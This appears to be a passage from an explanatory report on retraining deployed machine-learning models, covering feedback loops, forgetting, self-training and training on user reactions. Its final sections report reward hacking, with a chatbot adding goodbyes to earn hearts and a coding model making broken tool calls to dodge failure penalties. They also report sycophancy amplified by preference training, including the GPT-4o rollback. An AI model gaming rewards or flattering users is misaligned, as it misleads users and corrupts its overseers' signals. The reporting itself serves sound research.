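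A control would have helped separate the two explanations. The team could have retrained each model several times on the old data alone, with a new search for settings each time, and several times with the first wave added. The retraining procedure would be at fault if both groups scored about equally badly, and the new data would be at fault if only the second group did badly.

### Evidence for retraining sooner

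Other hospital studies favor faster updates. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that updating their model whenever they detected a shift worked better during the pandemic than leaving it frozen or updating it at fixed intervals. Using the previous 60 days of data worked best, and allowed time for outcomes to arrive. They seem to have chosen these settings on the same period they used to measure the benefit, so another hospital should expect a smaller gain.

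Roland and colleagues recommend retraining the Linz blood-test models frequently and giving more weight to recent samples, though they note that collecting new samples takes effort. It makes sense that this differs from Munich, because the Linz models had to recognize a new disease during its first year and had no earlier normal state to return to. In Munich, most of what predicted death after surgery in 2019 still predicted it in 2021.

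Weighting recent data heavily can also hurt a model's later performance. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared several ways of training a clinical model and tested them on later patients from a different health system, Duke. The version trained only on the latest year of data lost 11.5% of its performance within two years, more than any other version. The paper's proposed method lost 2.6%.

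### A shock that lasts 30 days

A simple calculation shows when updating does more harm than good. Suppose electricity demand falls 20 points below normal for 30 days and then recovers. A frozen model is wrong by 20 points on each of those days, for a total error of 600 points.

Now take a model that tracks the level of demand by exponential forgetting with a memory of m days. After t days of the shock its remaining error is 20 × e^(−t/m), which adds up to 20 × m × (1 − e^(−30/m)) over the 30 days. When demand returns to normal, the model is still adapted to the shock, and its forecasts are too low. This new error fades at the same rate and adds the same amount again:

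total error = 2 × 20 × m × (1 − e^(−30/m))

The total is 276 with a memory of 7 days, less than half that of the frozen model, and 1,020 with a memory of 90 days. Updating is worse than leaving the model frozen if the memory is longer than about 19 days.

However, a very short memory makes the model follow noise. With a memory of one day, the latest observation gets 63% of the weight. If demand is 10 points low one day for no lasting reason, the next forecast is 6.3 points too low. The last column of the table shows how much this increases the typical error on ordinary days, compared with a frozen model that has the right average.

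| Memory | Total error, 30-day shock | Total error in a year, lasting change | Extra error on ordinary days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 600 | 7,300 | None |
| 90 days | 1,020 | 1,769 | 0.3% |
| 19 days | 603 | 380 | 1.3% |
| 7 days | 276 | 140 | 3.5% |
| 1 day | 40 | 20 | 21% |

If the change is permanent, even the slowest of these trackers is far better than the frozen model. In general, updating reduces the total error if the memory is shorter than about 63% of the length of the shock. Updating a model with a 90-day memory therefore helps only if the change lasts more than about 143 days, and nobody knows at the start of a crisis how long it will last.

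The result also depends on counting every point of error equally. If losses instead grow with the square of the error, so that one error of 20 points is as bad as four of 10, updating beats the frozen model at every memory length in this example. With a 90-day memory, the total loss is about 10,200, compared with 12,000 for the frozen model. A grid operator for whom large errors are disproportionately expensive should therefore be more willing to update than a shop that loses about the same on every unsold item.

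A team can vary the length of a model's memory over time. The large Q in the French study made the filter's memory very short at the start of the lockdown and let it lengthen again as data came in. A team could do the same on the day restrictions end, when the model has to discard what it learned during the crisis.

Full retraining usually takes longer than a daily correction. Suppose the team collects data throughout the 30-day shock and releases a model fully adapted to it on the day the shock ends. The old model will already have accumulated the full 600 points of error, and the new one will add 20 more every day until someone replaces it.

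### What retraining costs

Retraining takes staff time, testing and computing, and every release carries some risk. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh these costs against the cost of errors. In their formula,

total cost = e × N × (α × number of retrainings + sum of error rates)

where α = c / (e × N)

Here c is the cost of one retraining, e is the cost of a mistake, and N is the number of predictions in each period. Suppose a bank's fraud model makes 10,000 predictions a month, a mistake costs €10 on average, and retraining costs €20,000. Then α is 0.2, so retraining pays for itself only if it lowers the monthly error rates by a total of at least 20 percentage points, such as 5 points a month for four months. If the disruption ends after two months, the bank would have done better to wait.

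Regol and colleagues found that when retraining is expensive, methods that retrain whenever they detect a shift do so far too often. Their method forecasts how the current model and a retrained one would perform, and it had lower total costs on all seven of their datasets. But it bases those forecasts on the record of past models, often no more than 10 or 20, which is little help in predicting how models will perform in an event with no precedent.

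In ordinary times, the exact retraining schedule seems not to matter much. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that the best interval for forecasting sales was three to four weeks in one dataset and eight to ten weeks in another. Models that forecast a range of possible sales needed retraining about twice as often. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that less frequent retraining often preserved accuracy and could make forecasts more stable from one update to the next. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) found that weekly or monthly retraining barely changed a bidder's revenue in the German market for reserve power, slightly raising it for some models and slightly lowering it for others.

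These results give a team little reason to retrain daily by default, but they do not settle what to do in the first month of a pandemic, when the old model may lose accuracy much faster than usual.

### A procedure for the decision

A team could make the decision in these steps:

1. **Check the data first.** A changed unit, a missing field or a new way of recording a diagnosis can look like a change in the world. Repairing the data is then better than teaching the model to expect the fault.
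2. **Count the outcomes since the change.** With a few dozen deaths or defaults, the team can adjust one or two numbers at most. If even the overall rate is too uncertain to adjust, as in Munich, it should wait or rely on a fallback.
3. **Make the smallest correction that addresses the error.** If the ranking still works but the probabilities are too high, recalibrate. If familiar inputs now count for more or less, adjust their weights. Retrain fully when the relations themselves have changed and there are enough cases to learn the new ones.
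4. **Write down why the change should last or reverse.** A lockdown will end at some point, whereas doctors will not forget a better treatment. The team can then estimate how many months of benefit retraining would bring and compare this with its cost.
5. **Train a control as well as a candidate.** The candidate includes the new data, with the crisis period labeled. The control uses only the old data and the same procedure. Repeating both several times shows how much of any difference comes from chance.
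6. **Run the old and new versions side by side on the same new cases.** Andonov and colleagues recommend this after an update, and it is just as useful before one, with only the old version's output going to staff. The team should look at the cases on which the versions disagree. If there are 40 and the new version is right on 28, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.
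7. **Keep the old version running after the switch.** The frozen trees in Munich recovered most of their accuracy within months, and a hospital that had deleted them would not have known. Where the predictions are numbers, the team can average the two versions and shift the weights as results come in, as in the French combination. Where staff act on the predictions, those actions can change the outcomes and distort the comparison, which is one form of feedback loop.
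8. **Give every crisis correction an expiry date.** Someone should have to renew it on the evidence of recent cases. The correction from Italy was the best available on the first two days of the French lockdown, but a month later its error was nearly twice that of the uncorrected model.

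## How repeated retraining can make a model worse

A model can get worse over many rounds of retraining even when a new version compares well with the one it replaces. When a team retrains a model repeatedly, each version learns from data that earlier versions influenced, or starts from weights that earlier training shaped. The model can then change the outcomes it later learns from, forget what it learned from older data, become worse at learning anything new, or learn to repeat its own mistakes.

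### Alerts that change the records

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and extra care prevents 60% of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Patients | Would deteriorate without alerts | Deteriorate with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 80 (40%) | 32 (16%) |
| Not flagged | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
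| All | 1,000 | 100 | 52 |

The hospital's records now show a risk of 16% among the flagged patients, although it would have been 40% without treatment. A model retrained on these records will underestimate how much risk such patients face without treatment. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs alter the data later used to train or judge it.

The loop also makes the model look worse than it is to anyone monitoring it. The model flagged 80% of the patients who would have deteriorated without intervention, but only 32 of the 52 who did deteriorate, or 62%. Deterioration followed 16% of its alerts, compared with 40% if no one had intervened. A team that saw only the 62% and 16% figures would conclude that the model was failing and might retrain it, even though its alerts had prevented 48 deteriorations.

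Retraining a model on the outcomes of treated patients can harm later patients. Suppose half of the flagged patients have a 60% risk of deteriorating without treatment and the other half have a 20% risk, and staff treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. With treatment, the recorded risks are 24% and 8%. The retrained model puts the lower-risk group below the threshold, so staff stop treating them, and 20 in every 100 deteriorate instead of 8. If the hospital trains the next version only on data from this latest period, that version will flag the group again. The group could keep gaining and losing alerts for years even though its underlying risk stays the same.

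### Two simulations of feedback

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this kind of loop in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records from about 130,000 intensive care admissions in Boston and New York. In one test, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model on the first period to predict deaths. They then simulated its use in the next period by changing the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients it had correctly flagged. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process, each time setting the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

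Even when alerts saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and raised the share of survivors with a false alarm from 56% to 73%. Performance fell mostly in the first one or two retrainings, then roughly leveled off. The American College of Physicians' I.M. Matters (2023) reports that in the final version of the study, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

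The treatment effect may not have caused all of this loss. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and that 1% of those who would otherwise have survived would die. If about 10% of all patients would have died, neglect changed roughly as many outcomes as treatment did, about four or five per 1,000 patients. Deaths among apparently low-risk patients are hard to predict, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths needs a much lower alert threshold. This could explain why average specificity fell from 0.60 when alerts had no effect to 0.48 when they saved 5% of the correctly flagged patients, but only to 0.41 when they saved 50%.

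A model can also distort the data used to train another model. In another test, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, which can lead to death. They trained a second model to predict deaths. When half of the first model's correct alerts prevented an injury, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data for the second model disappeared, and that model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. Freezing the kidney model would not have prevented this, because its alerts would still have changed who died.

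*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studied the opposite loop, in which an alert helps bring about the outcome it predicts. For example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch from curative to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the record, and the next version of the model becomes more likely to flag similar patients.

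One simulation of this effect used about 31,000 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly flagged a survivor, the simulation recorded a death. With a simple linear model, the false alarm rate on separate test patients kept rising across updates, while the AUROC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but the threshold had moved, so a team that watched only the AUROC would have missed the rise in false alarms.

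The simulation is extreme. A false alarm rate of 20% means 180 false alarms among 900 survivors, so recorded deaths would rise from 100 to 280 per 1,000 patients, an increase a hospital would notice without any statistics. Adam and colleagues call the simulation a worst case, and they found that the false alarm rate rose more slowly if doctors followed only some of the predictions.

Their comparison of update methods is also relevant to milder feedback loops. A regularly updated model did much better without feedback than one trained on the first two years and never updated, but with feedback the never-updated model did better. Updates that used only the newest data were the most vulnerable, and those that also included data from before the model's release were the least vulnerable. Relying mostly on recent data, which helped the French electricity forecasts adapt to lockdown, would therefore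 also make a hospital model learn from distorted outcomes faster.

Weather forecasts do not have this problem because they do not change the weather. Models that only diagnose are also less exposed to it, since treatment can't change which illness a patient already had. But Vaid and colleagues point out that a diagnostic model that gets sicker patients treated sooner can still distort the data for a later model that predicts their outcomes.

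### Detecting and correcting feedback

One warning sign is a change in the share of bad outcomes that the model had flagged. Adam and colleagues propose testing whether this share rises after the model's release. If a model had flagged 70 of 100 deaths and its 180 false alarms then also became deaths, the share would rise from 70% to 89% (250 of 280). Successful prevention lowers the share, as in the patient example, where it fell from 80% to 62%. The test needs a baseline from before staff see any alerts, and a pandemic could also shift the share by changing which patients die.

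A comparison group can separate these causes. The hospital calculates risk scores for a random group of patients but does not show staff the alerts, so these patients receive usual care. If the flagged patients in that group also do better than before, something other than the alerts must have helped, such as a new drug, and retraining should account for that improvement.

If the hospital in the example withheld alerts for 100 of its 1,000 patients, it would miss the chance to prevent about five deteriorations. It would also learn little, because only about 20 of the 100 would be flagged, and their observed risk could easily fall anywhere between 20% and 60%. Adam and colleagues argue against randomizing a model's decisions because doctors would lose trust in a system that treated two similar patients differently. Withholding alerts is easier to justify before anyone knows whether they help.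 For instance, a hospital could introduce the model one ward at a time, in random order, and use the wards still waiting as the comparison group.

Another option is to record which alerts staff acted on and leave those patients out of later training. In the simulations by Adam and colleagues, leaving every flagged patient out of the new data worked almost as well as removing only the records that were wrong. But in the patient example, this would leave out 80 of the 100 people who would have deteriorated. In a new epidemic, the model would learn about the disease mainly from patients it had not flagged.

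Vaid and colleagues also tried retraining without the patients whose alerts had led to action, and retraining with an added input that identified those patients. Neither fully repaired the model. The models with the added input relied on it too heavily and did worse on later patients. Hospitals would also need a reliable way to record how staff respond to each alert, which many lack.

If the hospital knows how well the treatment works, it can adjust for it:

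risk without treatment = recorded risk ÷ (1 − share of cases that treatment prevents)

In the example, 16% ÷ (1 − 0.6) gives the correct risk of 40%. But if the hospital thought that treatment prevented 40% of cases instead of 60%, it would estimate the risk at 27%, and if it thought 75%, it would estimate 64%. The formula also assumes that every flagged patient received the treatment. A trial can provide a good estimate of the treatment's effect, but no such trial will exist in the first weeks of a new disease.

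### Forgetting older conditions

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model is trained on new cases, can occur without any feedback. A neural network uses the same weights for many kinds of cases. Training on new cases changes those weights to reduce the error on the new ones, which can weaken older abilities unless the developer protects them. *CLeAN* (2026), a study of learning in changing environments, describes such forgetting as unavoidable in most continually trained models.

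Forgetting is a particular danger for rare events, because a model can learn from one crisis and then lose what it learned in the calm years before the next. Retraining from scratch only on recent data has a similar effect, even for models that are not neural networks. If a hospital always trained its model on the last two years of data, by summer 2022 the training data would have included no patients from spring 2020.

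Retraining can make a model much worse on older cases while barely changing its overall accuracy. Suppose a factory's inspection model is 95% accurate on an old product that makes up 5% of production. If retraining lowers its accuracy on that product to 55%, its overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points, and a small improvement on the newer products could cancel that out. Teams should therefore keep a fixed test set for each product, disease or past crisis that still matters, and report the scores separately.

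The order of training also matters. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look for defects in manufactured products, found that results depended on both the order of tasks and the type of model. A developer should test several orders, since an updating method that works when products arrive in one order may cause the model to forget more in another.

The most common remedy is replay, in which the developer stores some old cases and mixes them with the new ones during training. *Do Your Best and Get Enough Rest for Continual Learning* (2025) describes replay as highly effective, but it requires storage, and hospitals may have to delete patient records. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) describes an alternative in which the developer stores the network's internal representation of each case instead of the case itself. This takes less computing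 and reduces the privacy risk, but may not remove it.

Another option is to reconstruct approximate old data from the model itself, because a trained network's weights contain traces of the cases that shaped them. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) reconstruct such cases and add them to the new training data. They report large improvements on public image datasets and on machine data from the engineering company Bosch, where storing all the data is often impractical.

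A developer can also penalize changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method of this kind, minimizes

error on new data + (λ/2) × sum of F × (new weight − old weight)²

F measures how important each weight was for the old data, and λ sets the penalty's overall strength. Suppose a weight is now 0, the new data favor a value of 1, and the error on the new data is half the squared distance from 1. With λ = 1, the weight moves to 1 / (1 + F). An unimportant weight with F = 0.1 moves to 0.91, while an important one with F = 9 moves only to 0.10. The method doesn't require storing old cases, but it slows learning of anything that depends on the important weights.

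Both remedies assume that the patterns the model learned earlier are still correct. Replaying records of first-wave Covid-19 patients would keep the disease in the model's training data, but it would also train the model on the higher death rate from before doctors had learned to treat Covid-19. The team has to decide which old records describe conditions that could return and which describe relationships that no longer hold. Labeling the crisis period in the data, as in the electricity forecasts, can also help.

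Sometimes a team can avoid the problem by not retraining. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) points out that a new product need not change how earlier products look, so a factory can keep a separate frozen detector for each one. These detectors cannot forget, and they provide a baseline for judging whether repeated training helps. One continual method in the study at first got better at detecting anomalies in older products, but later losses offset the gain. The drawback of separate detectors is that the factory has to run many models and choose the right one each time. The approach also works only while the old products stay the same, and it is less safe to assume that patients or borrowers will.

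### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new tasks, however well it remembers old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated it with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

The researchers gave a network a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except for those feeding the final two outputs, which the researchers reset. They always tested the network on the task it had just learned, so forgetting earlier tasks could not explain a decline in accuracy.

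Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly doubling the error rate. By then the network did no better than a simple linear model. The researchers repeated the experiment 30 times for each training speed. The fastest setting did best on the first two tasks and then declined, while slower settings improved for a while before they also declined. An update method that works well for the first few rounds may therefore fail later.

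One likely cause is that some of the network's units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every training example, changing its weights slightly has no effect on the error, so training no longer changes it. Very large weights can cause a similar problem, because each training step then changes them by only a small proportion.

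The remedies that worked fit this explanation. A penalty that keeps weights small helped considerably, especially when the researchers also added small random changes to the weights. Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of the least useful units after every training example. This seemed to preserve the ability to learn indefinitely. Some standard techniques made the problem worse, including Adam, a widely used method for adjusting weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

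A hospital that updates its model four times a year would need 500 years to reach 2,000 updates. Its successive datasets would also resemble each other much more than unrelated pairs of objects do. The risk is greater for systems that change after every observation. It does not arise when a team trains each version from scratch, as the Munich researchers did with their surgical models. The experiment also used small networks, so the 12-point loss can't be used to predict what would happen to a large language model.

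But milder losses can appear much sooner. Dohare and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it ended up less accurate than one trained on all of it from the start. A team can check for this by occasionally training a new model from scratch on the same data as the updated one. If the new model does better on recent cases, the old weights are holding back the updated model's accuracy. The check requires a full training run and enough stored data.

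### Learning from unchecked answers

After a sudden change, a team may have thousands of new cases but no outcomes. Test-time adaptation tries to use such cases by adjusting the model while it is in use, without waiting for correct answers. A common approach is to make the model more certain of its own predictions by reducing their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p,

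entropy = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Entropy falls from 0.67 for a prediction of 60% to 0.06 for one of 99%. Lowering entropy, which makes the model more certain, can help if the data has changed only slightly. For example, if a new scanner makes images slightly darker and the model is still right about most of them, greater certainty will tend to move the doubtful cases toward the correct groups.

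But the formula does not depend on the correct answer, so a confident wrong answer scores as well as a confident right one. A model that declared every skin lesion harmless with complete certainty would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score. If 90% of the lesions were harmless, it would also be 90% accurate while missing every cancer. During long adaptation, small errors can push a model toward this kind of collapse, because each wrong answer it is trained on makes similar wrong answers more likely.

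Language models can also train on their own answers. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) describes systems that answer the same question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. Training then rewards the model for giving that answer. This method requires no human grading and works best for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can tell whether two answers match.

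Training a model on the majority of its own answers helps only on questions it already gets right more often than not. Suppose every question has one right answer and one plausible wrong one, and the model is right 70% of the time on some questions and 40% on the others. With enough attempts at each question, the majority answer will be right for the first group and wrong for the second. Training will make the model always give the majority answer, so its accuracy will rise to 100% on the first group and fall to 0% on the second.

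| Out of 100 questions | Right 70% of the time | Right 40% of the time | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 60 | 40 | 58% | 60% |
| After an event that makes many old answers wrong | 30 | 70 | 49% | 30% |

In ordinary conditions the training raises accuracy slightly, although the model now always fails on 40 of the questions that it used to get right some of the time. After the event, the same method lowers accuracy by 19 points. A chatbot that had learned a hospital's normal visiting hours might mostly repeat them during a lockdown, and the vote would then select the outdated answer. In both cases the trained model gives the same answer every time, so checking its consistency would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

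Training on generated text can also make a model lose knowledge of rare topics. If a topic appears in 1% of a model's output, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A new model trained only on a sample that omits the topic would learn nothing about it, so its output could not teach the topic to the next version. Larger samples are more likely to include a topic that common, but some topics will always be rare enough to disappear, and these may include the unusual conditions that matter in a crisis.

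The warning signs are that the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate on checked cases, and that its answers become less varied. A team can respond by collecting some true answers, keeping original human data in every training set, and regularly returning the model to its earlier weights. Collecting true answers takes experts' time, and returning to earlier weights also discards anything useful the model has learned since.

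If a model also chooses its own practice questions, its score can rise because the questions have become easier. The test questions should therefore come from outside the system, as they do in Jiang's work. Jiang also argues that researchers still lack the measurements to show that improvements come from self-training. A fair test would compare a self-training system with one that had the same amount of computing but no self-training.

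### Where continual learning has worked

These dangers do not make a frozen model the best choice in general. The German hospital models that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues tested kept their AUROC for up to four years without retraining, but a factory that introduces new products every few months can't expect the same.

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a study of such a case at Bosch, covering 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn from each new configuration while still working for older ones that remained in production. Bosch's machines generate so much data that it is often impossible to keep all of it and repeatedly retrain from scratch. The study combined continual learning with robust optimization, which looks for decisions that still work reasonably well if conditions differ from those expected.

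Continual learning predicted better than the alternatives and lowered cost-related measures by more than 40%. The alternatives included simply training further on new data, online learning, methods for adapting a model to new conditions, and a separate model for each configuration. This is strong evidence that a method designed to prevent forgetting can be worth its extra complexity. It is less informative about pandemics, because a manufacturer knows when it is introducing a new configuration and can prepare for it.

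Robots are a second example, with faster feedback. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts whether a robot's current attempt at a task will fail and keeps learning from the results. Given one failed and one successful attempt, it rated the failed one as riskier 85.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a frozen monitor, which doesn't keep learning. In the first 20 attempts after a change in conditions, the learning monitor raised an alarm in 79% to 95% of failed attempts, depending on the set of tasks, compared with 44% to 92% for the frozen one. Both gave false alarms in about 10% of successful attempts. The two monitors performed equally well just after each change, and the learning one did better than the frozen one as results came in.

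Its advantage came from getting true outcomes within minutes or less, whereas a model that predicts 28-day mortality has to wait weeks for them. Acting on the alarms could also remove some of those outcomes. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the attempt would have failed, just as nobody finds out whether a machine part would have broken if a technician replaces it after an alert. The company would need to let some attempts continue after an alarm, where a failure would do little damage, so that the monitor still has results to learn from.

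## Training on live users' reactions

Chatbots and coding assistants also get quick feedback. Within minutes, users press a thumbs-up button, keep or delete the code, or write back to complain. A company can train a model on these reactions, but a reaction shows only whether a user liked an answer, and people sometimes like wrong answers.

### From a reaction to a reward

Most users never rate an answer, so a company usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react. The reward model can then score any answer. Meta did this with its Meta AI chatbot, where users can attach a heart to a message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the steps:

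1. They collected a million conversations and recorded whether the chatbot's last message had received a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so they raised the share in this dataset to 10%.
2. They trained a reward model to estimate how likely a message was to receive a heart.
3. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one. A penalty kept it from moving too far from the original model.

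Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, using the judgments of expert annotators. The researchers fixed the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on hearts. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
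|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight earned 28% more hearts and was more cheerful, but it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. One user who typed gibberish got a goodbye after every message. People tend to send hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Training therefore rewarded goodbyes as well as pleasantness. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

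The farewells probably account for few of the extra hearts. About 20,800 more messages per million contained "bye", and even if those messages received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would add only about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. A bad habit can spread even when hardly any users like it, because the chatbot is trained on the reward model's estimate of users' reactions rather than on the reactions themselves. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalized the chatbot for rightly refusing a request.

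### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences increases it. In an idealized form, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

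Here β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards. The usual method of learning rewards from comparisons sets the difference in reward between two answers to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose that 60% of the time, people prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. Those odds are 1.5 to 1, so training multiplies the odds that the model agrees rather than corrects by 1.5 to the power β.

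If the model originally agreed with such mistakes 20% of the time, it will do so 27% of the time with β = 1, 46% with β = 3 and 94% with β = 10. With β = 10, the model almost never corrects the mistake, even though people would have preferred the correction in four comparisons out of ten.

The effect also depends on the model's initial confidence. With β = 3, a model that agreed with a mistake 1% of the time would now do so 3% of the time, while one that agreed 50% of the time would rise to 77%. In the first weeks of a pandemic, a model has learned nothing about the new disease and is likely to be uncertain, so users' mistaken beliefs would influence it most then.

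Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. They had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

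The researchers also suspect, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. Users do this whenever they give a thumbs-up.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5. This method requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, including agreement implied only by what an answer leaves out.

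### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. An update in April 2025 made it so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this sequence:

1. **Training.** OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
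2. **Offline tests.** The new version generally did well on the company's test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
3. **A/B test.** OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
4. **Hands-on testing.** Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.
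5. **Release.** OpenAI decided to go ahead because of the users' positive reactions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day.
6. **Reversal.** By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

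OpenAI is sure about what it did but less sure about why the model changed:

| Claim | OpenAI's confidence |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Stated as fact |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | Stated as fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
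| Each change contributed once combined with the others | "May have", as an early assessment |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

A few days earlier, OpenAI had said more simply in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams had found that the cause was giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. This fits OpenAI's explanation but is more certain than the company's own wording. Retraining the model without the new signal would test this directly, but neither OpenAI nor the journalists describe such a test.

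Changes that are harmless alone could together make training favor flattery. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest correction 1 point higher than flattery, and three changes each add 0.4 points to flattery's score. With any one change, the correction still scores 0.6 points higher, but with all three, flattery scores 0.2 points higher and training starts to push the model toward it. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

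The A/B test was also poor evidence, because it measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences and how much people used the chatbot. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so it would probably do well on the test whether or not its answers had improved. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, test users were also more likely to come back to the new version daily. The offline tests had looked good too, so the testers' unease was the only warning before release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison calls the decision to trust the numbers over those testers the biggest mistake.

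The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates, including that one, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update alone, because the conversations took place over months and the chatbot was sycophantic both before and after it.

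### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes software in which an AI agent writes and edits code. In March 2026 the company described how it was training its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of people at work. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle took about five hours:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, and the company turns billions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) into reward signals.
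2. Training adjusts all of the model's weights to make well-received behavior more likely.
3. The new version goes through a set of coding tests to catch any serious loss of ability.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users and starts again.

Cursor updates its model quickly because it wants the data to come from the version it is about to train. Users' reactions to an older version are a less reliable guide to improving a new one that behaves differently. Even with data from the current version, the signal is noisy and each update needs a lot of data.

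In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are useful but small. If the 3.13% is a relative change, and 10 in 100 responses had led to a dissatisfied message before, about 9.7 in 100 would now. Jackson and colleagues do not report the underlying rates or margins of error.

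Training also produced two faults. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model never received a penalty for one. The model began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a model scores 1 point for success and −1 for failure, and has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Training makes the penalized attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 100%, the broken call becomes more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures. A broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for an honest attempt.

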